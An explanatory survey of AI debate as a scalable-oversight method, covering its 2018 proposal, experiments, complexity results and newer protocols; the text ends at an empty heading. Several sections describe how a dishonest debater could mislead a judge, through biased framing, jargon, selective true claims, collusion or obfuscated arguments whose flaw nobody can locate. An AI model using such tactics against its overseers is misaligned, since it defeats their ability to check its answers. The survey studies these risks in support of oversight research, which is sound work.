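# AI debate as a method of scalable oversight: resistance to manipulation, and its limits when values are disputed

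## What AI debate is and what it is meant to achieve

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people responsible for them. Two systems argue over a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI system, decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train models. It is part of scalable oversight, a field that looks for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks their supervisors cannot check unaided.

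### The supervision problem

Developers train language models partly by asking people which of several answers they prefer and adjusting the model to produce more answers of that kind, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The method rewards answers that people approve of, so it favors true answers only as far as those people can tell good answers from bad ones. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that when the people giving feedback cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones, training teaches models to sound truthful whether or not they are.

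Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how much a supervisor can do alone. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture. A person cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can still recognise a good performance. For a third group, a person cannot judge the result even with an explanation, because the behaviour is too complicated or the flaw too subtle. A second AI system could point out flaws, but its criticism might itself be flawed, and so might any reply. They propose debate as a response to this regress, with objections continuing until they reach a point small enough for the judge to settle.

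This can happen even when the model does not intend to deceive. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine a plan to hand AI safety research over to AI agents, and warn that human approval of such work does not show that it is correct. Training on human reviewers' feedback removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are concentrated where reviewers are least likely to look.

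The meaning of "scalable oversight" has shifted a little. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes a 2016 definition about making good use of scarce human attention and a 2022 definition about supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. Debate addresses both problems, but the second is harder and is the main reason for interest in the method. The same paper found no documented case of a leading AI developer using a scalable oversight protocol in production, so debate remains a research proposal.

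### The proposal of 2018

In a debate, two AI agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements, up to a fixed limit. A human reads the exchange and picks the winner. The human might be told, for example, to reward whichever agent said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's win is the other's loss.

Irving and colleagues illustrate AI debate with a person who asks where to go on holiday. An agent called Alice proposes Alaska, and her opponent, Bob, proposes Bali. The person leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the person's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no further point that could change the person's mind, she resigns and Bali wins.

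The person in this example never sees a full comparison of the two places. The debate follows a single line of argument, and an agent who abandons that line loses. If Alice had answered the Bali proposal by switching to Hawaii, she would have conceded that Alaska was not the best choice. A single line can be enough because each agent has an incentive to raise its strongest objection, so the objections it leaves out are unlikely to change the result. Irving and colleagues compare this to a game of Go, where an amateur who could not evaluate a move can still learn something about an opening by watching two experts play it out and counting the score. They also proved that in an idealised version of debate, a judge with limited computing power can settle questions far too large for it to check directly.

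The judge's confidence during the debate is unreliable. The person may have forgotten about the passport and felt certain of Bali after Bob's first statement, then felt equally certain of Alaska after Alice's reply. The debate therefore continues, even if the judge feels sure, until one side has nothing left to say that would change the verdict.

The purpose of debate is to train the agents. Once they have learned to debate, a user can ask one of them a question and take its opening answer. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes the goal as a game in which honesty is each debater's best strategy, so that a system trained to play well becomes honest. The method offers at most a good reward signal. OpenAI's public announcement of the work, *AI safety via debate* (2018), states that debate does not guarantee that a model will keep behaving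 well in unfamiliar conditions.

Debate depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to keep a story consistent with every fact the judge might check. The opponent needs to find only one flaw in the story, and it is able to do so because the same model can play both sides. Neither agent has to lie, since both may defend the same answer if they think it is right. Rewarding both agents when both are honest would defeat the method, because developers have no independent way to measure honesty and the agents could collude on a consistent set of lies.

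The claim depends on judges as much as on debaters, because a refutation helps only if the judge understands it and is willing to accept it. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical one that could hold for some questions and fail for others. They also saw a difficulty with questions that depend on many weak pieces of evidence, since a debate pursues one line of argument at a time and the answer may depend on how all the pieces add up. Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, later gave this same difficulty, the weighing of related evidence, as the reason existing debate protocols may not be good enough for supervising AI safety research.

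### The image experiment

Language models in 2018 could not debate well enough to test the idea, so Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. Two debaters saw the whole image, and one had to argue for the correct digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels to the judge, six in total in one version and four in another. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only those pixels. Neither debater could fake a pixel, so the dishonest debater could mislead the judge only by choosing which real pixels to reveal.

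The researchers had trained the judge on randomly chosen pixels. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels and 48.2% from four. When debaters chose the pixels, and both named their digit before the first move, the honest side won on 88.9% of images with six pixels and 85.2% with four. OpenAI's explanation is that an image probably contains more pixels that are convincing evidence for the true digit than for a false one.

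Much of the gain came from the rule that debaters name a digit first. In a looser version, the liar named no digit and won whenever the judge guessed wrong. The honest debater's success rate then fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four, still above the random baseline but by much less. Another rule helped the liar by letting debaters reveal only pixels in the written stroke, so an honest debater could not point to the empty spot where an 8 would have had ink. The successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, with a 5 passing for an 8 or a 4 for a 9.

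This experiment is encouraging but narrow evidence for the bet. All the evidence the judge saw was genuine, and the judge had no opinions for a debater to flatter. The debaters had more information than the judge, which is only a stand-in for being more intelligent. They also didn't learn to debate, because a search procedure with full access to the judge chose their moves. The experiment therefore suggests that honesty wins when both sides play this game almost perfectly, but it doesn't show whether training would ever lead a model to play that way.

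### Four procedures and one question

Researchers use "debate" for two practices, and experiments on both usually include a simpler procedure for comparison. Suppose a shopkeeper wants to know whether a 200-page lease permits subletting but has no time to read it. Clause 14 permits subletting, but clause 92 withdraws that permission for shops, so the right answer is no.

Irving and colleagues proposed **judged debate**, in which two AI debaters argue before a human or weaker AI judge, who decides which is right. Suppose a shopkeeper wants to know whether a 200-page lease allows subletting. One debater argues that it does and quotes clause 14, while the other disagrees and quotes clause 92. The shopkeeper can then decide after reading two clauses instead of the whole lease.

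In **consultancy**, a single model argues for one answer without an opponent. The shopkeeper can ask it questions, but a consultant arguing for yes has no reason to bring up clause 92. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline for judged debate. They assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time and give it twice the space, so that the judge reads as much argument as in a debate. They regard it as a worst case of training on human feedback, with one expert whom the judge cannot trust and nobody to contradict it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, prefer "open consultancy", in which the model defends an answer it produced itself. The choice affects how well debate compares with consultancy, because a consultant that must defend an answer it would reject may argue badly. Consultancy is also common outside the laboratory.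 Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, observe that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge.

In **majority voting**, participants answer independently, without arguing, and the most common answer wins. If two of three models stop reading the lease at clause 14 and the third reaches clause 92, the shopkeeper gets a yes by two votes to one and never learns why the third model disagreed.

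**Group debate**, which the literature calls multi-agent debate, starts from the same three answers. Each model then reads the others' answers and revises its own, and the group may repeat this for several rounds. The model that found clause 92 might persuade the other two, or they might persuade it and leave the shopkeeper with a unanimous wrong answer. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) developed a version with several copies of one model and compared it with majority voting. *Debate or Vote* (2025) describes group debate formally. A network specifies which models see one another's answers, the exchange runs for a fixed number of rounds, and a rule such as majority voting usually produces the final answer. When that rule is majority voting, a debate with zero rounds is the same as a majority vote, so comparing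 the two isolates what the discussion adds.

Judged debate and group debate have little in common beyond the name. In judged debate, the debaters are rewarded for convincing an outside judge, and the purpose is to let a weaker party supervise a stronger one. Group debate has no outside judge and no reward for persuasion, and its purpose is to produce a better answer. Evidence that one method works is therefore not evidence that the other does.

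### Facts and values

The question about the lease has a right answer, but many questions that people want help with do not have one in the same sense. In the original holiday example, one person travels, so that person's taste decides whether Bali's warmth counts in its favour. Suppose instead that two friends are travelling together and disagree about whether a passport can arrive in time. This is a factual disagreement, one that would end if both shared all the evidence and reasoned well, and a call to the passport office settles it. Now suppose that they agree about the passport, the prices and the weather, but one wants a beach and the other wants glaciers. This is a value disagreement. It remains when the parties agree on the facts, because they weigh outcomes differently.

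The philosopher C. L. Stevenson similarly distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Most ethical arguments involve both, according to a chapter summary from Oxford University Press. Science can usually settle the disagreements in belief, which sometimes brings attitudes closer together, but people can agree on all the facts and still be in conflict. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a call for experiments on human judges, applies the same idea to AI, arguing that people would probably still disagree about which actions are good even if they had unlimited knowledge and time to think.

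The difference between facts and values matters for the 2018 bet that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A debater can refute a lie about a passport by pointing to a fact that contradicts it, but no fact contradicts a preference for glaciers, and it is not obvious what would make an answer about values correct. Irving and colleagues conceded that a reader could believe in debate for telling cats from dogs and still doubt it for complex moral questions. Buhl and colleagues leave value judgements out of their plan for debate training.

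### Where manipulation can come from

Manipulation is a participant's deliberate attempt to move the outcome away from the one honest participation would give. A model that answers yes after reading clause 92 is manipulating, whereas one that answers yes because it stopped reading at clause 14 has made a mistake.

A dishonest debater of this sort threatens both judged debate and consultancy. Judged debate offers some protection because the opponent can quote the missing clause. Consultancy has no opponent, so the judge must rely on their own questions to uncover it.

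A dishonest model can do more harm in a group debate than in a plain vote. In a vote, it controls only one vote, which matters when the result is close. In a debate, the other models read its reasoning and may adopt it, so its influence can grow with each round. Du and colleagues noted that their models were rather "agreeable", perhaps because of training on human feedback, and an agreeable group is easy to mislead.

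Another kind of persuader exploits the judge's biases, which threatens any procedure that has a judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) study four such techniques: creating an early impression that affects how the judge interprets what follows, using technical vocabulary that adds no substance, writing at greater length, and relying on fallacies that readers tend to overlook. A debater can use these techniques to defend a true answer as well as a false one. They are also hard for an opponent to counter, since a long or jargon-filled argument may contain no false statement to refute.

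A debater can manipulate the judge even when the verdict is correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a debater who wins with only accurate claims, but selects, frames and orders them to shape what the judge believes about something else. The model that rightly argues against subletting could choose its quotations so that the shopkeeper also comes to distrust the landlord. Checking only the answer about subletting would miss this, so the outcome has to include what else the judge comes to believe during the debate.

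Finally, voters can misreport their preferences. This is a problem for majority voting and for the vote that ends many group debates, especially when the dispute is about values. Suppose a larger group of friends is choosing between Alaska, Bali and Iceland. One of them likes Alaska best but expects it to lose, so votes for Iceland to keep the group from going to Bali. The others can't verify that friend's real preference the way anyone can verify clause 92 by opening the lease.

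## How arguing lets a limited judge check a long claim

The shopkeeper in the lease dispute could settle the matter by reading two clauses. Many claims can't be checked so quickly, because they depend on thousands of steps, any of which could be wrong. Irving and colleagues proposed recursion for these claims. One debater splits its claim into parts, the opponent picks the part it disputes, and the first debater splits that part again. They continue until the disputed part is small enough for the judge to check.

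### Halving a ledger

Suppose a company's ledger lists 1,024 invoices and the judge has time to look at only one. Alice says the invoices add up to £51,300. Bob, who can add as well as Alice, knows the true total is £51,200. Alice must now give a total for each half of the ledger. Her two figures have to add up to £51,300, or the judge will notice, so at least one of them is wrong. She gives £25,700 for the first 512 invoices and £25,600 for the rest. The first figure should also be £25,600, so Bob disputes it.

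Alice then splits the first half into two sets of 256. Again, she can put the extra £100 in either set or divide it between them, but she cannot get rid of it. After ten rounds, only invoice 387 is still in dispute. Alice claims it is for £150, but the judge opens it and finds £50. The judge has done ten additions and read one invoice. A ledger of a million invoices would take only twenty rounds.

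If Alice had given the true total, she could have given true figures at every step, and Bob would have ended up disputing a correct invoice. So the honest side wins in either role, provided the judge can tell whether the parts add up to the whole and Bob knows which part is wrong.

Debaters can narrow an argument in words in the same way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes one AI system that writes a large change to a program and another that reviews it. The reviewer claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a single step, which relies on a software library. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. The judge can look up the version number without understanding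 the rest of the program.

A judge may have to rule on a step whose terms they don't know. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, where the debate ends at an inference about mathematical objects the judge has never heard of. If both debaters accept the premises, a careful judge can still check whether the conclusion follows from them. The paper leaves open whether people can do this reliably, or whether a debater could get them to accept a flawed inference.

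### The analogy with complexity theory

Complexity theory sorts questions by how fast the work of answering them grows as the questions get longer. The work grows in polynomial time if doubling the length of the question multiplies the work by no more than a fixed factor, such as four or eight. The work grows exponentially if each added symbol doubles it, and long questions soon become impractical to answer. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm limited to polynomial time and asked which questions it could settle with different kinds of help.

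Alone, the judge can settle the questions in a class called P, which are those it can solve in polynomial time. With one adviser, it can also settle questions in NP, where a "yes" has a proof that the judge can check quickly. For example, a timetable without clashes may be very hard to find but is easy to check. The one-adviser setup corresponds to ordinary training on human feedback.

In a debate with one exchange, Alice makes a statement, her opponent Bob replies, and the judge decides. Alice can force a win only if she has a statement that defeats every possible reply. With two exchanges, she needs a first statement that lets her answer any reply from Bob with a second statement that defeats every further reply. Each additional round lets the judge settle harder questions. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle any question in PSPACE,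 the class of questions a computer could settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took.

A debate can check a very long computation in few rounds because each round halves the part in dispute. A computer with 100 bits of memory can run for about 10<sup>30</sup> steps before it repeats itself. One debater, Alice, states what the memory held at the end of the run and halfway through. Her opponent, Bob, says which half contains an error, and Alice then states what the memory held at the midpoint of that half. After a hundred rounds they disagree about only one step, which the judge can check. The memory must be small because Alice has to write out its contents for the judge to read.

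PSPACE includes questions such as who wins a game of Go with a limited number of moves, or exactly how many primes lie below a very large number. This form of debate cannot settle questions outside PSPACE. The judge reads only a short transcript, so a computer with enough memory for one transcript could try all possible debates in turn and see who wins.

The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, because Bob must be able to tell which half of a run of 10<sup>30</sup> steps contains the error. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect trained models to reach all of PSPACE, but they take it to show that the judge need not be what limits the method. They also point out that the simple halving method can fail when the process under discussion involves chance. Alice can choose random events that are each plausible but together lead to an extremely improbable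 result, so Bob has no single wrong step to point to. Fixing the random events in advance, as part of the question, restores the guarantee in theory, but they doubt that real debaters could learn to play that version.

### How much the judge must read

Human attention is limited, so it matters how much of a debate the judge has to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the debate query complexity of a question as the smallest number of bits (single yes-or-no symbols) that a judge must read from the question and the debate to reach the right verdict.

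In their method, Alice writes out the result of every step in a calculation, which may fill millions of lines, and Bob points to one step that doesn't follow. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one item in a million, and Bob needs log<sub>2</sub>(*s*) bits to point to one of *s* steps. The judge reads where Bob is pointing, Alice's result for that step and the step's two inputs, for a total of log<sub>2</sub>(*s*) + 3 bits. If the judge's own task in a debate is long, Alice can write that out too and let Bob look for an error in it. The researchers use this to show that a judge can settle any question in PSPACE by reading a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

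For a question a million bits long, they estimate that the judge needs to read around 20 bits. That is close to the minimum when every bit of the question matters, because 20 yes-or-no answers can lead a judge to only about a million different places. Longer calculations require somewhat more reading. By the same formula, a judge checking a trillion steps would read only 43 bits.

These figures count symbols in a formal calculation, and a person reading an argument in English needs far more than 43 bits to understand one disputed step. The proof again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. The paper lists as open questions whether the saving remains with weaker debaters and whether it occurs in debates between real language models.

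### When telling the truth wins

The ledger debate works because Alice has to commit to subtotals. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied a simpler game in which debaters can only reveal evidence, as in the 2018 image experiment, where they revealed pixels. A list of features describes the world, and the question has an answer between 0 and 1. Both debaters see every feature. Each states an answer, and then they take turns revealing one feature at a time, with *N* turns each. The judge starts with accurate odds and updates them correctly, but ignores the fact that the debaters chose what to reveal. A debater's score is the distance between the judge's final belief and the opponent's answer, minus the distance between that belief and the debater's own answer.

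The true answer wins this game if it depends on no more than *N* features, because either debater alone can reveal them all. With one more relevant feature, the result can be as wrong as possible. Suppose a building must pass eleven tests to pass inspection, it has passed them all, and each debater has ten turns. The honest debater can reveal only ten passes, while the liar uses its turns to reveal irrelevant features, such as the colour of the paint. If passes are rare enough, the judge still expects that the building failed the eleventh test and sides with the liar. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because one side needs a longer argument than the other.

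Other questions keep the judge uncertain until the end. If the question is whether the building passed an odd number of tests, and each test is equally likely to be passed or failed, the first ten results don't help the judge predict the answer. If passes are rare, the judge feels confident after every turn but reverses its view each time a new pass appears. A dishonest debater can also stall. It might point out that the inspector's certificate lacks a signature, which forces the honest side to spend a turn producing a signed copy. Enough such objections will use up the honest side's turns.

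Debate does better when each piece of evidence bears on the answer independently, as the pros and cons of buying a car roughly do. Each side makes its strongest points, and their effects on the judge add up. The remaining error depends on the difference in weight between the points each side had no time to make. If both sides make their strongest points first, the judge can stop once the losing side's remaining points are too weak to change the result. The model also suggests a test for any debate, which is to swap the speaking order and treat the outcome with suspicion if it changes much.

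Some of this model's simplifications favor debate. Its judge reasons almost perfectly, and its debaters never lie about a feature, because the judge could catch them. But the lack of subtotals counts against debate, since each debater would need 1,024 turns for the ledger's 1,024 invoices before the guarantee applied. Kovařík and Carey consider broad claims that a debater must then stand by critical to debate's success, but they left them for later models.

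### Debates between people

In 2019 a team at OpenAI tested debate with people. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes debates over short but tricky physics problems, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. Two debaters who understood the problem argued before a judge who did not know the physics, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate.

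Free-form debates fell short of this even when capable judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them and steered the discussion away from their weak points. The team then made the debates recursive. In each round, each debater supported its position with two to four brief claims and objected to the other debater's claims, and the next round took up one disputed objection. The judge decided the whole debate on the last round.

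The new rules made ambiguity a bigger problem. In one debate about an iceberg with air trapped inside, the dishonest debater argued that the iceberg sinks lower when the air escapes, so its displacement increases and the water spills over. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but that of the ice and air together does not. If challenged, the debater could defend the increase by saying that "the iceberg" meant only the ice, and defend the spill by saying that it included the air. This was difficult to explain to a judge in 250 characters.

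The team's remedy was **cross-examination**. A debater may put questions to a copy of its opponent, saved at the moment the opponent made a statement. The copy does not know which part of the argument later came under attack, so it cannot choose the convenient meaning. If it always says that "the iceberg" means the ice, the honest debater attacks the claim about the spill. If its answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. Since people cannot be copied, the human debaters went back to the earlier point and replayed the debate when an answer surprised their opponent. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) use the same name for their rule that Alice writes out a whole calculation and Bob points to one step.)

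Cross-examination seemed to help in practice. In theory, it extends the class of questions that debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, where proofs may be exponentially long. This result also requires debaters with unlimited computing power.

### Arguments whose error nobody can find

The researchers had answers to evasion and ambiguity, but then found a problem they could not fix. Barnes and Christiano (2020) report in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often build an **obfuscated argument**, a false argument split into many steps whose error neither debater can find with reasonable effort.

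In formal logic, a debater can build an argument for a false claim, F, that contains one error nobody can locate. The debater picks another claim, A, that seems as likely to be true as false, and argues that A is true and that if A is true, so is F. Exactly one of these two statements is false. If A is true, it is the second, because F is false, and if A is false, it is the first. Nobody knows which, because nobody knows whether A is true. The debater then defends each statement in the same way, which gives four statements with one error among them, then eight. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, one of which is false.

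This resembles the ledger, except that Bob could do the sums and trace the extra £100 to one invoice. Here the honest debater has to guess at every split, and all ten guesses are right in only one debate out of 1,024 on average. In the rest, the judge examines a true statement and the liar wins. The physics arguments were less tidy, but dishonest debaters built them in a similar way, from plausible claims that would support the wrong answer if the judge accepted them.

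The honest debater can be sure that the argument is wrong without knowing where if it has a separate reason to reject the conclusion. For example, quick tests show that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, is not prime, without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater who says that it is prime can argue that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these statements must be false. But an opponent who could always tell which one to dispute could use that ability to find the factors, which no known method can do in a reasonable time.

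Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular argument would fool a judge. The honest debater could explain that factoring is hard, so a failure to find a factor proves little. Explaining what is suspicious about a physics argument is often harder. Barnes played both sides of one debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. The distances had to be equal if no energy was lost, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. Yet an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, led to the opposite conclusion, and Barnes could not find the faulty step.

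An honest debater has to do more than say that an argument contains a mistake they cannot locate, because a liar can say the same about a sound argument. If the judge accepts this objection, long honest arguments lose, and if the judge rejects it, long dishonest ones win. The judge cannot easily tell the two cases apart by checking the steps. Two honest physics arguments already ran to about 30 statements each with less than half of the detail filled in. At the lowest level of the arguments, the largest disagreement was between near certainty and 96%, and judges often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

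Cross-examination does not help against an obfuscated argument, because it works by exposing what a debater meant or already knew. Every statement in such an argument can have a single clear meaning, and the dishonest debater can answer every question consistently. The debater does not know where the error is, so questioning an earlier copy of it cannot reveal the location.

### What this does to the 2018 guarantee

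The PSPACE result depends on Bob choosing a wrong part in every round. Unlimited debaters can always do this, but limited ones may have to guess. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes the worst case, in which Alice answers a long series of sub-questions, exactly one answer is wrong, and neither debater knows which. Bob then has to check every step, so recursion does not save the work it was supposed to save.

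Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters are themselves limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who may also make random checks. In the 2018 analogy, debate then achieves about as much as a single adviser who writes out the whole argument. If someone has time to check all of that argument, the debate is no longer necessary.

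Experts often know things for reasons they cannot explain. A physicist who has spent years solving similar problems may recognise a wrong answer, but an argument that a layperson could check would be long and would have little to do with how the physicist reached the conclusion. Similarly, a trained model's intuitions might give it the right answer without helping it find the flaw in an opponent's argument.

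The human experiments show that such arguments are possible outside cryptography, but not how common they would be in AI debates. The researchers believed they could build one for every physics question they studied, but they did not measure how often judges fell for them and had not systematically asked other experts to look for the errors. The tactic was also less clearly useful in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater had easier tricks. Models might be better than the human debaters at building these arguments, or at finding their flaws.

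Barnes and Christiano would still trust an argument that is small enough to check throughout, or one that could be wrong only if many of its steps were wrong. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a more fragile argument, a claim that rests on the support of 50 out of 99 published papers. If even one of those 50 papers is bad, the claim loses its majority, so an opponent who does not know which one to suspect has to check them all. Later protocols require debaters to avoid arguments this fragile.

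## Protocols that guard against arguments nobody can refute

A dishonest debater wins with an obfuscated argument because the honest debater has to say which part is wrong and has no way of knowing. Researchers have since designed three protocols that remove the need to guess. In doubly-efficient debate, one debater writes out the whole argument and the opponent checks every line. In prover-estimator debate, the opponent states how uncertain they are instead of choosing a part to dispute. In fractional block sensitivity debate, the opponent picks a part at random, and the first debater may not use an argument in which a random pick would probably miss the error.

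### Writing out the whole argument

The 2018 guarantee assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. A protocol could satisfy it even if the honest side had to search through every possible answer to win, which no real model can do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) sets a stricter standard. If a problem takes *T* steps to solve, the honest debater may use only slightly more steps in the debate (on the order of *T* log *T*) and must beat an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of questions people answer must not grow with the length of the argument.

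The paper on doubly-efficient debate gives the example of a language model that drafts legal contracts. Every passage has to be right, since misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, but paying experts to read a whole contract for each training example would be far too expensive. In this kind of debate, Alice writes out a complete justification of the contract in steps small enough for a person to judge. Bob reads all of it and points to one step he thinks is wrong. A person checks that step, and Alice wins if it is correct.

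Alice can't hide an error by splitting claims further, because she has already written out every step. In the physics debates, dishonest debaters relied on statements that neither side could evaluate. Here a person could judge each line, and Bob can predict that judgment, so he finds the error by going through the lines. This takes him about as long as Alice took to write them.

The theory treats human judgement as a black box that the debaters and the judge can consult. The debaters predict from their training what a person would say, while the judge's questions go to a real person. Only the judge's questions take up human time, so developers could train models on much longer arguments without asking people more questions. After training, the two models, Alice and Bob, still debate each question, but no person takes part, and the user trusts Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

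People often disagree, so a second version of the protocol treats each judgement as the probability that a randomly chosen person would say yes. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps college students learn and plans to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice leaves out one study and estimates a 3/4 probability that a person would see a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes this, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 3/4.

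If Bob accepts the figure, the debaters decide at random whether the study counts as flawed. Each asks a separate copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers, keep only the fractional part, and count the study as flawed if the result is 3/4 or less. Neither debater can control the result alone, whereas the simple halving method let Alice choose the random events.

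Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long argument, so the guarantee depends on a number, *K*, that limits their effect. If each probability is off by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer may be off by at most *K* points. For example, suppose 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question. A few wrongly recorded answers barely change the share who said yes, but a single one changes whether the number of yes answers is odd or even. The method suits questions like what share said yes, where *K* is small.

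When *K* is small, the honest side wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate raises that probability. The number of human judgements grows with the square of *K* but does not depend on the length of the argument. Even when *K* is 1, though, the published protocol, followed literally, requires tens of millions of judgements on the disputed step.

Doubly-efficient debate also gives up the main advantage of recursion, that the debaters examine only a small part of the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out that for a large change to a program, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of code works and answer every plausible objection in advance. The guarantee covers any solution whose justification a very patient person could check from beginning to end, but a highly capable model may reach correct conclusions that have no such justification of manageable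 length. The proof also assumes that the debaters predict human judgements very accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2024) leave open whether rougher predictions would be enough.

### Estimating instead of choosing

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in June 2025, brings recursion back. Alice, the prover, says whether a claim is true, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that it is. Each round then has three moves:

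1. Alice splits the current claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, covering every combination of true and false.
3. Alice picks one subclaim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.

Alice gains points when Bob's new estimates differ from his earlier ones in the direction she predicted, and loses points when they differ in the other direction. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last subclaim, and this ruling replaces Bob's new estimates in scoring the last round. Alice also receives a small reward at the start, which is larger the more Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer. Bob's score is the negative of Alice's.

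The RSA-2048 argument shows why this helps. Alice says the number is prime and splits this into ten claims, each that it has no factor in a certain range. Suppose exactly one claim is false, and both debaters think each is equally likely to be the false one. Under the old rules, Bob had to pick one, and nine times out of ten he would pick a true one. Now he can say that RSA-2048 is certainly not prime, that exactly one of the ten claims is false, and that each has a 90% chance of being true.

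Alice now has to bet against one of these figures. If she says that 90% is too low for some range, she gains 0.1 the nine times out of ten that she is right and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing. If she splits the range into ten smaller ones, Bob rates each of the new claims at 99%, and she is no better off.

Bob has to give probabilities for combinations of claims, because giving each claim a separate probability would make him contradict himself. If ten independent claims each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all ten were true would be about 35%. That would imply a 35% chance that RSA-2048 is prime, after Bob had said that it certainly was not, and Alice could score from the difference.

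### What the estimator can guarantee

The soundness proof extends this reasoning to every strategy Alice might use. For each one, there is a Bob whose probabilities Alice cannot, on average, tell apart from the truth, and he needs only moderately more computing power than she does. The proof constructs these probabilities by starting with equal values for every combination of answers and correcting them whenever a test based on Alice's own abilities would reveal an error. After a limited number of corrections, no such test remains.

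Nobody could carry out this procedure, because each correction requires the true answers. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Training would have to produce him some other way, and a first attempt to train language models on this game failed.

Bob's work also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims, because each one doubles the number of combinations. The bound on his computing power contains a factor of 2<sup>3*q*</sup> for *q* subclaims, which is more than a billion when *q* is ten. Alice can therefore split each claim into only a few parts.

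The guarantee holds on average over many questions. Lying lowers Alice's expected score, so training should favor honesty, but a particular debate may still reward a wrong answer.

### Why an honest argument has to be stable

A dishonest Bob can use the same method against a sound argument. Suppose Alice presents a correct proof with 100 steps. Bob says that exactly one step is false and that each step has a 99% chance of being true. Alice knows that all 100 steps are correct, so Bob is wrong about the proof as a whole, but whichever step she picks, his figure is off by only one percentage point.

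Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to have **stability**. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever the probability of error in each subclaim is at most *ε*, the probability of error in the main claim is at most *ρ* times *ε*. For the proof with 100 steps, *ρ* is 100, because an error of one percentage point in each step can make the conclusion completely wrong. If a conclusion needs a majority of studies to support it and two thirds do, *ρ* is only 4. Brown-Cohen and colleagues revised the definition of stability in July 2026 to correct an error in their main theorem.

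The scoring rules multiply the stakes by *ρ* in each round to make up for Bob's small errors. If Bob starts with a false estimate, he must either return to the truth in a later round, and so contradict himself, or keep giving false estimates until the person contradicts him. The higher stakes ensure that Alice then gains at least as much as she lost from his earlier false estimates. The protocol's completeness guarantee is that an honest Alice with a stable argument can secure a minimum score, however powerful Bob is, provided that she can answer every subclaim correctly.

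The minimum score shrinks as *ρ* grows. With *d* rounds, the developers need on the order of *ρ*<sup>*d*</sup> debates before the difference between honesty and dishonesty gives a useful training signal. Three rounds take about 64 debates when *ρ* is 4 and about a million when *ρ* is 100.

Soundness does not depend on stability. Bob may defeat a true argument of Alice's if it is unstable, but she still cannot gain on average from making false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as a limit on usefulness, not safety. Developers could also detect the problem, because Alice's average score would stay below the minimum that honest, stable arguments guarantee.

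Alice could make an argument stable by supporting each claim with many independent pieces of evidence and letting the majority decide. A programmer could similarly use many tests, none of which alone settles whether the code works. But the protocol does not check whether the evidence is independent. If all the tests share a mistaken assumption, they can all pass while the code is wrong. When Alice relies on this technique, safety depends on someone establishing independence by other means.

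### Leaders and followers

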